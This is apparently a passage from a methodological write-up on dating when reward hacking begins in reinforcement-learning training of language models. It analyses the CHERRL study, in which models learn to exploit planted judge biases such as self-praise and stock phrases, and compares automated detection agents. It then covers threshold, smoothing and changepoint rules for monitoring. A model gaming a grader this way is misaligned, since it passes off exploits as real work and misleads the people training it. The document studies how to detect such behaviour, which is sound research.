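A direct test of threshold choice comes from CHERRL, a training environment that *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduced in June 2026 and later revised. In rubric-based training, a language model grades each answer against a written list of criteria. Such judges tend to have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a model starts to exploit one of them. The CHERRL team planted a single known bias instead. One judge grades the answer on the criteria, and a second judge, running on the same language model, only checks whether the answer has a chosen feature. The training reward is

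proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise.

The team trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, HealthBench (medical questions) and VerInstruct (instruction following), and tried four biases on each: particular words or phrases ("lexical"), a warm closing tone, self-praise, and a rigid three-part format. Six of the eight settings produced hacking. The team attributes the two exceptions, the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench, to the rarity of those features in those domains.

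Onset in CHERRL depends on two signals. The *reward gap* is the average difference between the proxy reward and the clean score. Since the bonus adds either 0.5 or nothing, the gap is half the share of answers that earn the bonus. *Shortcut prevalence* is the share of high-scoring answers (proxy reward of at least 0.99) that match a text pattern written for the planted bias. CHERRL computes prevalence only at steps with more than 20 high-scoring answers, and smooths both signals by averaging each step with the two before and the two after.

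The team then combines three levels for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four levels for prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). Each of the 12 pairs gives a candidate onset, the first step at which both smoothed signals have reached their levels. The team takes the most common candidate as the run's official onset and chooses the earlier step if there is a tie. The earliest and latest candidates form an interval around it.

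| Run | Most common onset | Interval | Width in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |

The choice among these thresholds hardly moves the onset in four of the runs, but in the VerInstruct format run it moves the onset by almost half its value.

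Most of the difference comes from how fast prevalence rose. In the HealthBench lexical run, the target phrase reached 20% prevalence at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111, or about 2 points per step. The three gap levels correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of answers earning the bonus. At 2 points per step, the rise from 16% to 24% takes 4 steps, which is the width of the interval. In the VerInstruct format run, a smoothed measure of prevalence reached 20% at step 171, 25% at step 224 and 30% at step 311. Each point took about 14 steps, roughly thirty times as long as in the HealthBench run.

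The format run was probably shallow because the format is hard to write. When the team asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded in 66% of 300 trials for the format and in 95% to 100% for the other three. The VerInstruct lexical run has a wide interval because the rewarded words were already fairly common before the model began to exploit them, so the lower thresholds lie close to the background rate.

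### What the most common onset means

In five of the six runs, CHERRL's official onset is the earliest of the 12 candidates, although the paper describes it as a representative of them rather than as the left edge of the interval. The method makes this likely. A candidate onset needs both signals, so the later signal sets the step. If the reward gap is always later, changing the prevalence level has no effect, and the 12 threshold pairs produce only three different steps, each occurring four times. The tie-break then picks the earliest. If prevalence is always later, there are four steps, each occurring three times, and the tie-break again picks the earliest. In both cases the "most common" onset is the one at the lowest thresholds, and it is no more common than the others. The median candidate would be a better summary of a run whose candidates are spread over 142 steps.

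Measuring prevalence only among high-scoring answers also makes the prevalence signal easy to trigger. An answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to enter the high-scoring group, compared with 0.99 without it. Suppose that 5% of answers contain the shortcut, that 40% of all answers have a clean score of at least 0.49, and that 4% have at least 0.99. If the shortcut is unrelated to quality, about a third of the high-scoring group then contains it, which exceeds even the strictest prevalence level. The reward gap at that point is only 0.025. The team restricted the measure to high scorers to capture behaviour the biased judge favours, but the restriction may mean that the reward gap alone determines most onsets.

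The 12 pairs also cover only a small part of the range that researchers use, since all of them mark when the shortcut becomes noticeable. A reward gap equivalent to the 50% threshold of Deng and colleagues would be 0.25, more than twice the highest level in the grid. Leaving out higher thresholds makes little difference for the HealthBench lexical run, where prevalence rose from 20% to 60% in only 18 steps. It matters more for the format run, where growth was slowing. Prevalence there took 53 steps to rise from 20% to 25% and another 87 to reach 30%. At the later pace it would reach 50% around step 660, if it ever did. The published interval of 142 steps is therefore a lower limit on how far the choice of definition can move the onset in that run.

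### Comparisons that survive and comparisons that do not

A wide interval matters only if it is large compared with the effect being studied. The team repeated two settings with a smaller and a larger bonus, and the outcomes differed sharply.

| Size of bonus | HealthBench, lexical | VerInstruct, format |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 (133–141) | 316 (316–360+) |
| 0.5 | 91 (91–95) | 301 (301–443) |
| 1.0 | 70 (70–81) | 262 (262–360+) |

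For the lexical bias, a larger bonus brought the onset forward by 63 steps, and the three intervals do not overlap, so the effect appears with any of the 12 pairs. For the format bias, the official onset came 54 steps earlier, but the intervals overlap almost completely. (The entries "360+" presumably mean that some candidates had not occurred by step 360.) Someone who defined onset by prevalence alone would conclude that the size of the bonus made no difference in the format runs, because prevalence passed 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169 for the three bonus sizes, and 30% at steps 311, 311 and 312.

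The team's main claim about timing is that a bias is discovered sooner when it tends to accompany good answers. The team measured this association with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. The two runs with the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, had the latest onsets, at steps 478 and 460. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between ratio and onset is −0.83. Replacing the official onsets with the latest candidates leaves the correlation unchanged because the runs stay in the same order.

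The claim is more sensitive to the choice of early window. Over the first 60 steps, the ratio is 0.86 for the format run and 0.91 for the HealthBench lexical run, which is consistent with the format run's later onset. Over the first 30 steps, the ratios are 1.01 and 0.78, so the format bias accompanies good answers more closely than the lexical bias does, even though its onset came 210 steps later.

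Each setting also has only one run at a given bonus, so the intervals show how precisely an onset can be dated on a single curve, not how much it would change with another seed. In the experiments of Deng and colleagues, which used the same Qwen3-4B model on a different loophole, the median onset of five runs differed from that of five others by 23.5% on average. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, two single runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 40% on average. CHERRL's runs may vary less, but if they varied even a quarter as much, the HealthBench lexical onset would typically differ by about nine steps between two seeds, more than twice the width of its interval. The difference between onsets at steps 68 and 478 would probably remain if the runs were repeated, but the one between steps 91 and 116 might not.

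### What human graders confirmed

In the revised version of *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, five of the authors checked whether the onsets correspond to something a reader can see. They graded 120 samples of high-scoring answers for the planted shortcut without knowing which part of training the samples came from. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.897, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Nearly all disagreements were between adjacent grades.

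Such high agreement means that the shortcuts are recognisable and that the graders applied the scale in the same way. It doesn't confirm the onset dates, because five graders could agree perfectly about every answer and still find the shortcut equally common before and after the supposed onset.

An earlier version of the audit compared samples from before and after the candidate onsets. Two authors graded the samples, and a third settled disagreements. The grades were 0 for absent, 1 for weak and 2 for stable or dominant. The "before" samples came from 10 to 30 steps before the earliest candidate onset, and the "after" samples came from 10 to 40 steps after the latest one.

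| Run | Mean grade before | Around onset | After | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, format | 0.40 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 57% |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 63% |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 1.60 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 80% |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 1.60 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 97% |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 97% |
| HealthBench, lexical | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 97% |

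The mean grade rose from "before" to "after" in five of the six runs, which supports the general placement of the onsets. But the mean grade did not change in the HealthBench lexical run, which has the narrowest interval. The graders found the closing phrase in every sampled answer from all three periods. A threshold rule can give a very precise date for a change that readers of the high-scoring answers cannot see. The format run has the clearest rise in the audit, but also the widest interval and the lowest agreement between graders.

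Some of this flatness may come from sampling only high-scoring answers, since the bonus helps answers with the shortcut reach that group early on. Judging by the reported percentages, each period also had only about ten samples, so small differences in the means are unreliable. The team concludes that its onsets mark the start of stable, well-rewarded exploitation, not the first appearance of the shortcut. This is sensible, but the "before" grades of 1.60 in both self-praise runs suggest that exploitation was already fairly stable among the high scorers.

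### Ranking systems that look for the onset

CHERRL's onsets also serve as the correct answers for testing automated detectors. The team built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language-model agent that searches a training log for the start of hacking. It can read the prompts, answers, criteria and proxy scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, measures how often the shortcut occurs and narrows down the step where it becomes common. The team compared RHDA with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on four models and given the same logs.

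Predictions can be scored against the official onset or against the whole interval. If the interval is used, any prediction inside it has an error of zero. The errors in the last column below are calculated by scoring the published predictions against the latest candidate. Each error is the total over the six runs, in steps.

| System | From official onset | From interval | From latest candidate |
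|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 124 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 95 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 184 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 269 | 86 | 125 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 274 | 224 | 396 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 420 | 329 | 460 |

Claude Code's error, measured from the official onset, is about the same with Sonnet (269 steps) as with Opus (274 steps). Measured from the interval, the error is much smaller with Sonnet (86 steps) than with Opus (224 steps). The format run accounts for most of this. Sonnet predicted step 437 in that run, which is 136 steps after the official onset but inside the interval. Opus predicted step 121, which is 180 steps too early on either measure.

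The six systems rank in the same order in the first two columns, but in the third the two versions of RHDA swap places and Sonnet overtakes Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus. The latest candidate onset comes from the team's own grid, just as the official onset does. RHDA's lead over the best Claude Code system therefore depends on which onset is the reference. RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus leads Sonnet by 149 steps on the first measure and by one step on the third.

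Part of the error arises because the systems and the team defined onset differently. None of the systems had the team's thresholds, so each had to decide how much of a shortcut counts as an onset. In the format run, five of the six systems placed the onset between steps 331 and 437, later than the official step 301 but within the interval. The team observed that when RHDA was allowed more searches in this run, it often chose a later step with stronger evidence over the earliest threshold crossing. A score that penalises that choice measures whether the agent uses a threshold as low as the team's, as well as how carefully it searched.

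Scoring by interval removes this penalty but creates another distortion, because it allows the largest errors on the runs where the onset is least defined. RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus has a total interval error of 11 steps, all from two HealthBench runs with intervals 4 and 6 steps wide. Its estimate for the format run is 82 steps from the official onset but adds nothing to that total.

When a system finds no onset in a run, that run adds nothing to its total error, so a system that misses onsets can have a lower total than one that finds them all. A simpler baseline, which reads the trained model's reasoning at 16 evenly spaced steps with three examples at each, missed the onset in all three HealthBench runs. On the other three runs, it was somewhat closer than Sonnet, with errors adding up to 217 steps compared with Sonnet's 253. Sonnet also found the three HealthBench onsets, with a combined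 error of only 16 steps, which raised its total to 269 while the baseline's stayed at 217.

### Low thresholds and high thresholds

The case for a low threshold is that hacks do harm before they become common. Each rewarded hack makes further hacks more likely, and a warning is most useful while there is still time to close the loophole. The invented run from the previous section illustrates the harm of waiting.

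| Threshold | Onset step | Hacks rewarded before onset | Correct solutions at onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94 | 54 | 20.9% |
| 5% | 103 | 130 | 21.1% |
| 10% | 111 | 280 | 20.6% |
| 25% | 122 | 760 | 17.7% |
| 50% | 133 | 1,830 | 12.1% |

Raising the threshold from 10% to 50% delays the alarm by only 22 steps, but training rewards more than six times as many hacks in the meantime. By then the share of correct solutions has fallen back to about 12%, its level before training. A 50% threshold is therefore a poor alarm even in a run where both thresholds place the onset at nearly the same step.

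One reason to set a high threshold is to avoid false alarms. A few mislabelled rollouts or one unusual batch can trigger a low threshold. Ordinary failures can also resemble the exploit. Among rollouts that passed only the visible examples in the Lazy loophole, Deng and colleagues found that plain incorrect programs were relatively common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, although hard-coding eventually took over. A low threshold could therefore date the onset to a time when most of the counted rollouts were simply incorrect programs.

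A high threshold also marks when hacking becomes dominant, which a rate of 5% does not indicate. It has a practical advantage too. A logistic curve that rises towards 100% is steepest at 50%, so the onset depends least on the exact threshold there. In the invented run, moving the threshold from 50% to 51% shifts the crossing by less than half a step, while moving it from 2% to 3% shifts it by about four. Low thresholds therefore give the earliest warning, but they are also where two research teams with slightly different thresholds will disagree most about the date.

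### Choosing a level by its consequences

Neither argument singles out a number until someone specifies what the onset is for. Suppose a team wants to stop training when the model is best at the real task. Let c be the share of non-hacking rollouts that are correct and p the hack rate, so that the share of correct solutions among all rollouts is (1−p)c. If the log-odds of hacking rise by r per step, hacking reduces this share by a fraction rp per step, while honest learning raises it by the relative growth rate of c, written g. True performance peaks when the two are equal:

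p = g / r.

In the invented run, c grows by about 0.45% of its value per step around the peak and r is 0.1, which gives a threshold of about 4.5%. The right threshold would rise to 9% if honest learning were twice as fast, and fall to a little over 2% if hacking spread twice as fast.

The exact threshold matters less than this formula might suggest. In the invented run, the nearly flat stretch around the peak covers hack rates from about 0.15% to 21%. Any threshold in that range would yield an almost equally good model, even though the onset could differ by more than 50 steps. By contrast, moving the threshold from 10% to 50%, as in the earlier comparison, shifts the onset only a little but has a large practical effect.

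Teams with other purposes need other thresholds. A team that wants to repair the loophole may need only one confirmed hack, and the right threshold depends on how much time the team has to check suspicious rollouts. If the concern is what the model learns from being rewarded for cheating, the number of hacks rewarded so far is a more direct measure than the current hack rate. If the team can return to an earlier checkpoint, much of the harm from a late alarm is wasted computing time. The 4-billion-parameter runs of Deng and colleagues used about a quarter of a GPU-hour per step, so waiting another 22 steps would use about 6 more GPU-hours.

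The onset date may not matter when comparing countermeasures. Wong and colleagues train long enough for any hacking to develop fully, then mainly ask what share of runs ended up hacking. A rule based on dominance suits that purpose because an early warning would have no use.

Because the onset varies between runs, a team planning a stopping step in advance has to choose how much worse it is to stop too late than too early. One of Deng and colleagues' error measures penalises a predicted onset that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early by the same amount. Under that weighting, the best stopping step is the 20th percentile of the onset distribution, so about one run in five will already have crossed the threshold by then. A team that considered late stopping nineteen times as bad as early stopping would plan for the 5th percentile, which ten runs per recipe are too few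 to estimate well.

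## How do noise and smoothing shift the onset?

Noise tends to make a threshold onset too early. The observed hack rate scatters around the true rate, and a rule that takes the first crossing places the onset at the first batch that happens to contain enough hacks, even if later batches contain fewer. Each step where the true rate is below the threshold is another chance of a premature onset, so a run with a long flat stretch is more likely to have one.

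If q is the probability that one batch reaches the threshold by luck, and batches are independent, then

P(at least one false crossing in T steps) = 1 − (1−q)^T.

### A model that never changes

Suppose the true hack rate stays at 0.5% for all 200 steps of a run and the threshold is 2%. In a batch of 256 rollouts, 2% is 5.12 rollouts, so crossing the threshold takes at least 6 hacks, while the average batch contains 1.28. Under the binomial distribution, the probability q of a crossing at any given step is 0.20%, so about 33% of runs cross the threshold at least once in 200 steps.

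With 64 rollouts per step, 2 hacks are enough to cross the threshold, and q rises to 4.1%. Almost every run (99.98%) then gets an onset, half of them by step 17. Because hacks come in whole numbers, the measured rate jumps from 1.6% (1 of 64) to 3.1% (2 of 64), and any threshold between those two values would give the same onsets.

Under these assumptions, requiring three crossings in a row makes a false onset much less likely. A run of 200 steps has 198 places where such a streak could start, and the probability of a streak at each is q³. With 256 rollouts, the chance of a false onset falls from 33% to about 1.6 in a million. With 64 rollouts, it falls to 1.3%.

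These figures assume that rollouts within a batch are independent, that batches are independent of each other, that every label is correct, and that a chance excess of hacks in one batch doesn't change the true rate. The last assumption fails in real training because the update rewards those extra hacks and so raises the true rate a little, which means some early threshold crossings are the start of the real rise. The figures are distorted more when rollouts within a batch are not independent.

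### Sixteen attempts at the same problem

Wong and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both build a standard batch from 16 problems with 16 rollouts each. Attempts at one problem tend to resemble each other, which widens the error of the observed rate. Statisticians describe the loss of information with the *design effect*,

1 + (m−1)ρ,

where m is the number of rollouts per problem and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between problems. Dividing the number of rollouts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With m = 16 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 5.5, and 256 rollouts are worth about 47 independent ones. At a hack rate of 50%, the standard error rises from 3.1 to 7.3 percentage points.

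A correlation of 0.3 is plausible, given how consistently models succeed or fail at the same task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the same questions up to 64 times each. On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest value was for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, which it answered correctly only 6.6% of the time. These figures are for correct answers, and the correlation for rare hacks could be quite different. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 rollouts per problem from the untrained model, which should be enough to estimate the correlation for hacks.

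The effective sample size is convenient for standard errors but unreliable for rare events. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes putting it into a binomial formula as only a first-order heuristic. For the unchanging model, the heuristic treats each batch as 47 independent rollouts, of which one hack is enough to pass 2%, and gives q = 21%. A fuller calculation, which draws each problem's hack rate from a beta distribution with a mean of 0.5% and ρ = 0.3, gives q = 7.7%. The heuristic overestimates q by a factor of almost three, although it correctly predicts that false crossings become common.

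Threshold crossings become common because correlated hacks cluster in a few groups. With independent rollouts, about 7.7% of the groups of 16 would contain a hack, nearly always just one. With a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.3, only 2.6% of groups contain any, but those groups average three each, so one hackable problem can push the whole batch over the threshold.

| Chance of a false onset in 200 steps | 256 independent rollouts | 64 independent rollouts | 256 rollouts, 16 per problem, ρ = 0.3 |
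|---|---|---|---|
| One crossing | 33% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| Three crossings in a row | 0.00016% | 1.3% | 8% |

The three-in-a-row rule still helps when hacks are clumped, but the 8% chance is about 50,000 times the 1.6 in a million calculated by assuming independence.

The same clumping affects the share of correct answers, which Wong and colleagues compare with a 6% floor to identify collapsed runs. With a correlation of 0.5, about one in seven batches from the untrained model would fall below 6% just because they contained hard problems. Wong and colleagues observed collapses only under certain settings, so they presumably judged runs on something steadier than single batches, such as the ten-step averages in their charts.

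### How early is a noisy onset?

In the extreme case, noise causes a false crossing during a flat stretch. Noise also makes the measured onset earlier in a run that does start to hack. The invented run from the earlier sections, in which the odds of hacking grow by about 10.5% per step from step 40 onwards, shows roughly how large this shift can be.

| Rollouts per step | Median first crossing of 2% | Median first crossing of 50% |
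|---|---|---|
| No noise | 94 | 133 |
| 256, independent | 91 | 132 |
| 64, independent | 85 | 131 |
| 256, 16 per problem, ρ = 0.3 | 78 | 131 |

With a 50% threshold, the curve is so steep at the crossing that noise can make the onset only a step or two early. Deng and colleagues' t50 is the first crossing of the unsmoothed curve, which is good enough for a steep run. With a 2% threshold, the onset can come 16 steps early, when the true rate is still 0.4%. A low threshold gives an early warning, but part of that lead comes from noise and varies with the batch size.

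When two recipes use different numbers of rollouts, the one with the smaller batch has the noisier series and so gets the earlier onset, even if both models change at the same pace. Deng and colleagues found the opposite, with an earlier onset when there were more rollouts per problem. Noise can't explain that result, since the less noisy series should have had the later onset.

### The order of the problems

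The observed hack rate can also rise because the problems change while the model stays the same. In the coding experiments of Wong and colleagues, one pass through the 992 training problems takes 62 steps at 16 problems per step. Suppose a frozen model hacks a tenth of these problems in 5% of its attempts and never hacks the others, for an average rate of 0.5%. If the problems come in order from least to most hackable, the observed rate is zero for 55 steps and then about 5% for the last six. A threshold of 2% would put the onset near the end of the pass, and so would the three-in-a-row rule, because all of the last six batches consist of hackable problems.

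Deng and colleagues include two recipes that sort problems by the untrained model's hack rate, one from low to high and the other from high to low. While hacks are rare, sorting alone could not bring a batch's hack rate close to their 50% threshold. But later in training, when the model hacks some problems 80% of the time and others 20%, the order can determine which batch reaches 50% first. The order also affects what the model learns, and the raw series does not separate this from the effect of which problems are in each batch.

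Shuffling the training data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the seed sets the order of the training data as well as the other random choices. Two runs with different seeds therefore train on different training problems at any given step, which causes some of the difference between their onsets.

One correction is to compare the observed rate on each scheduled batch with the rate expected from the starting model on that batch. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 rollouts per problem, which would make this possible for their recipes. In the frozen example, the observed and expected rates would rise together at step 56, and the apparent onset would disappear.

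### More rollouts, or a fixed set of problems

A larger sample reduces noise, but how much depends on where the extra rollouts go. As the number of rollouts per problem, m, grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between rollouts on the same problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives an example from repeated ratings by language models. On one benchmark, the correlation between ratings of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

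With ρ = 0.3, the effective sample from 16 problems can't exceed 53 independent rollouts, however many attempts each one gets. Going from 16 attempts per problem to 64, the most that Deng and colleagues tried, quadruples the number of rollouts but raises the effective sample only from 47 to 51. Doubling the number of problems instead would raise it to 93. Mustahsan and colleagues likewise find that, for evaluations in general, a fixed number of trials gives the smallest variance when spread over as many tasks as possible. In their example, the standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks and 4 trials of each than with 10 tasks and 40 trials of each.

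A GRPO batch can't follow this advice fully, because the algorithm has to compare several attempts at each problem, but a separate evaluation can. If the model attempts the same problems at every evaluation, differences between problems and task order no longer add noise to the changes over time. The remaining noise comes from the randomness of individual attempts. At a hack rate of 50% and ρ = 0.3, the standard error for 256 rollouts falls from 7.3 points with fresh problems to 2.6 with fixed ones, slightly below the simple binomial figure.

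Wong and colleagues kept 238 problems out of training and use them to compare models before and after training. Attempting each problem once after every step would nearly double the number of rollouts, but doing so every ten steps would add only about 9%. Unlike the rate on training problems, the rate on held-out problems shows whether hacking has spread to new problems, and it can miss an exploit that the model has so far learned to use on only a few of the training problems.

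### Averages

Averaging over neighbouring steps needs no extra rollouts. With 64 independent rollouts per step and a constant hack rate of 0.5%, at least one single batch reaches 2% in nearly all runs. A ten-step trailing average, which covers the current step and the nine before it, reaches 2% at some point in fewer than 0.6% of runs.

Smoothing delays the measured onset. If the hack rate rises in a straight line, a trailing average over w steps lags it by (w−1)/2 steps, or 4.5 steps for a window of ten. In the early, exponential part of the invented run, the lag is about 4 steps. A researcher analyzing the run afterwards can subtract this predictable lag, but an alarm during training will go off late.

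A centred average uses the same number of steps on either side and has almost no lag on a straight or gently curved stretch. But it needs future data, so CHERRL's five-step window can't produce a value for step 100 until step 102. This doesn't matter when analysing a finished run, but it delays live monitoring. Near the end of a run, the later steps are missing and the window becomes lopsided, which affects the estimate of a late onset.

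A single extreme batch can distort either kind of average. If one batch has a hack rate of 20% and its neighbours have none, a ten-step average reaches 2% and stays there for ten steps. Requiring the average to exceed the threshold for three consecutive steps adds no protection, because all three values include the same batch. Such a rule helps only if it requires more consecutive steps than the averaging window contains.

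### Persistence rules in published work

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026), the most explicit recent example in reinforcement learning, meets that condition. It fixed its rule before launching a set of 160-step runs. The rule defines onset as the earliest step at which the ten-step trailing average of hacking reaches 20% and then stays at 10% or more for the next 20 steps. After the first ten of those 20 steps, the average no longer includes any of the rollouts that brought it to 20%. Because the second threshold is lower, a brief dip to 15% doesn't cancel a real onset.

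In the invented run, the true rate passes 20% at step 119 and the trailing average does so at step 123. The rule would date the onset to step 123, but nobody could confirm it before step 143, when about 75% of rollouts are hacks. This delay doesn't matter for comparing finished runs, but it makes the rule far too slow as a signal to stop training. The rule also misses onsets near the end of a run, because in a run of 160 steps, an average that first reaches 20% after step 140 doesn't have the 20 further steps it needs to qualify.

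Persistence rules miss brief episodes by design. If a model hacked in every rollout for two steps and then stopped, a rule that requires a longer streak would give no onset, even though training would have rewarded 512 hacks at 256 rollouts per step. Such rules are suitable for finding when hacking took over, but not for checking whether the model was ever rewarded for cheating.

A shorter streak delays the onset less. With 256 independent rollouts, the three-in-a-row rule moves the median onset for the 2% threshold in the invented run from step 91 to step 96, confirmed at step 98. The true crossing is at step 94, so the median onset goes from three steps early to two steps late.

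Research on *grokking*, in which a small network's test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted its training data, faces the same problem and uses more varied rules. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires accuracy above its threshold at three consecutive evaluations, because at high learning rates accuracy can cross the threshold repeatedly. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) requires accuracy above its threshold at the crossing and at the next three evaluations. For one task, it also kept only runs with a long plateau and a concentrated rise. Of 177 runs that ended with a test accuracy of at least 95%, 105 met all its criteria. Such a filter makes dates more precise partly by discarding runs that are hard to date, so dates may be less precise for runs in general.

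Which step in the streak is reported can matter more than the length of the streak. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) dates grokking to the last of six successful checks in one experiment and to the first of five in another. The six checks are 100 updates apart, so the first convention gives a date 500 updates after the streak began. The paper points out the difference in conventions, which readers comparing the dates might otherwise mistake for a difference in training speed.

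### Baselines and false alarms

Many rules measure a rise from a baseline, and the baseline is noisy too. If the true exploit rate stays at 10%, each evaluation samples 200 independent outputs, and the rule requires a rise of 5 points over step 0, then a step 0 reading of exactly 10% gives each later evaluation about a 2% chance of qualifying. With a step 0 reading of 7%, the chance is about 20%. Every later comparison uses the same low reading, so requiring two qualifying evaluations in a row gives less protection than it would if the errors were independent. Averaging several evaluations of the untrained model makes the baseline less noisy and takes little compute.

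A longer baseline taken during training can also mislead, because the quantity may already be drifting. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tested indicators meant to predict grokking. Each triggered when it rose three standard deviations above its average over an initial window. One of them, calculated from the network's first-layer weights, triggered before grokking in all 15 runs. But the window's length determined when it triggered. In nearly every run, this was the first logged step after the window ended, and lengthening the window from 2,500 to 10,000 steps cut the median warning from 10,000 steps to 2,500. The indicator also triggered in all five runs with random labels, where there was nothing to generalise.

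That last check also works for reward hacking. A team can run the untrained model through the planned schedule of problems without updating it, apply the onset rule to the resulting series, and count how often the rule finds an onset. This replay includes the clumping and task order that the simple formula leaves out, and it requires only the rollouts. Repeating it with several seeds gives a false-onset rate for the rule as the team will use it.

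### Onset between checkpoints

When a team evaluates every k steps, a crossing at one evaluation means the rate reached the threshold somewhere in the k steps since the previous one. Reporting the later step puts the onset k/2 steps late on average. However, evaluating less often also leaves fewer opportunities for the measured rate to cross the threshold by chance. In the example with 256 independent rollouts, evaluating every tenth step instead of every step reduces the chance of a false onset in 200 steps from 33% to 4%.

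The evaluation interval matters most when two onsets are close together. Lyu and colleagues evaluated every ten steps and found that, in one run, the onset of a second exploit came ten steps after that of the first. Each onset could have happened at any point in the ten steps before it was recorded, so even without noise the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 20 steps. This uncertainty matters much less for the 130-step gap they found in another run.

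Interpolation can narrow the interval if the shape of the curve is known. Suppose the hack rate is 5% at step 100 and 40% at step 120. A straight line puts the 20% crossing near step 109, while a straight line in log-odds, which corresponds to logistic growth, puts it near step 112. The difference comes entirely from the assumed curve. It is safer to report the interval itself, which survival analysis can also handle.

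A coarse grid can also miss an event. In the Muon experiments, a log with one entry every 100 steps recorded the first collapse of one run at step 17,500, close to the true step of 17,494, but in another run it missed brief early failures that monitoring at every update detected. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) evaluated accuracy every 200 epochs (passes through the training data), kept the first threshold crossing as its preregistered outcome, and separately reported when accuracy crossed the threshold for good. It describes both the crossings and the relapses as resolved only at those 200-epoch intervals.

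The number of rollouts sampled at each checkpoint also limits how precisely the onset can be dated. The simple monitors in the CHERRL comparison read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. A sample of three doesn't have a 50% chance of including a hack until the hack rate reaches about 21%. In a run of 500 steps, the checkpoints would be about 33 steps apart. If the hack rate rose slowly, such a monitor could therefore date the onset dozens of steps late, even if it recognised every hack it read.

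## Can changepoint detection replace a threshold?

A changepoint method looks for the step at which the process behind the hacks changed, whereas a threshold rule finds the step at which hacking crosses a chosen level. In the invented run from the earlier sections, the process changes at step 40, when the log-odds of hacking start to climb. A method that could find this step would remove the need to choose a level.

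Most changepoint methods assume a sudden switch from one stable state to another, but hacking usually spreads gradually. Some methods, such as the cumulative-sum test and Bayesian online detection, are suited to raising an alarm during training, soon after the change, using only the batches so far. Others, such as penalised segmentation and broken-line fits, are suited to locating the change after training, using the whole log.

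### The cumulative-sum test

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954 for industrial quality control. The user specifies a rate before the change and a rate after it. The score for each new batch is the logarithm of how many times more probable the batch is under the second rate than under the first. The test adds up the scores, resets the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a level h.

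Take a change from 0.5% to 2% with 256 independent rollouts per step. A hack is four times as probable at the higher rate, and any other rollout is slightly less probable. For a batch with k hacks, the score is

k × ln(0.02/0.005) + (256 − k) × ln(0.98/0.995) ≈ 1.40k − 3.89.

A batch with two hacks or fewer therefore lowers the sum, and one with three or more raises it. Here are eight batches, with scores from the unrounded formula:

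| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Score | −2.49 | 1.72 | −3.89 | −1.09 | 3.12 | 0.32 | 4.52 | 1.72 |
| Sum | 0 | 1.72 | 0 | 0 | 3.12 | 3.43 | 7.95 | 9.67 |

With h = 8, the test raises an alarm at batch 8. The sum was last at zero after batch 4, so the natural estimate is that the change happened between batches 4 and 5. Only batch 7 has a hack rate above 2%, but the test combines the evidence from four moderately high batches, which a threshold rule would check one at a time.

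### False alarms against delay

Raising h makes false alarms rarer and real alarms later. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains the usual measures of these effects, which are the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed and the expected delay in detecting a real change. The average time until a false alarm can be converted into the probability of one in a run of fixed length, because the waiting time is approximately exponential, as *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows. The following values assume independent rollouts and come from tracking the probabilities of the sum step by step.

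| Alarm level h | Average steps to a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm in 200 steps | Average steps to detect a jump to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 360 | 42% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2,500 | 8% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 24,000 | 0.8% | 3.3 |

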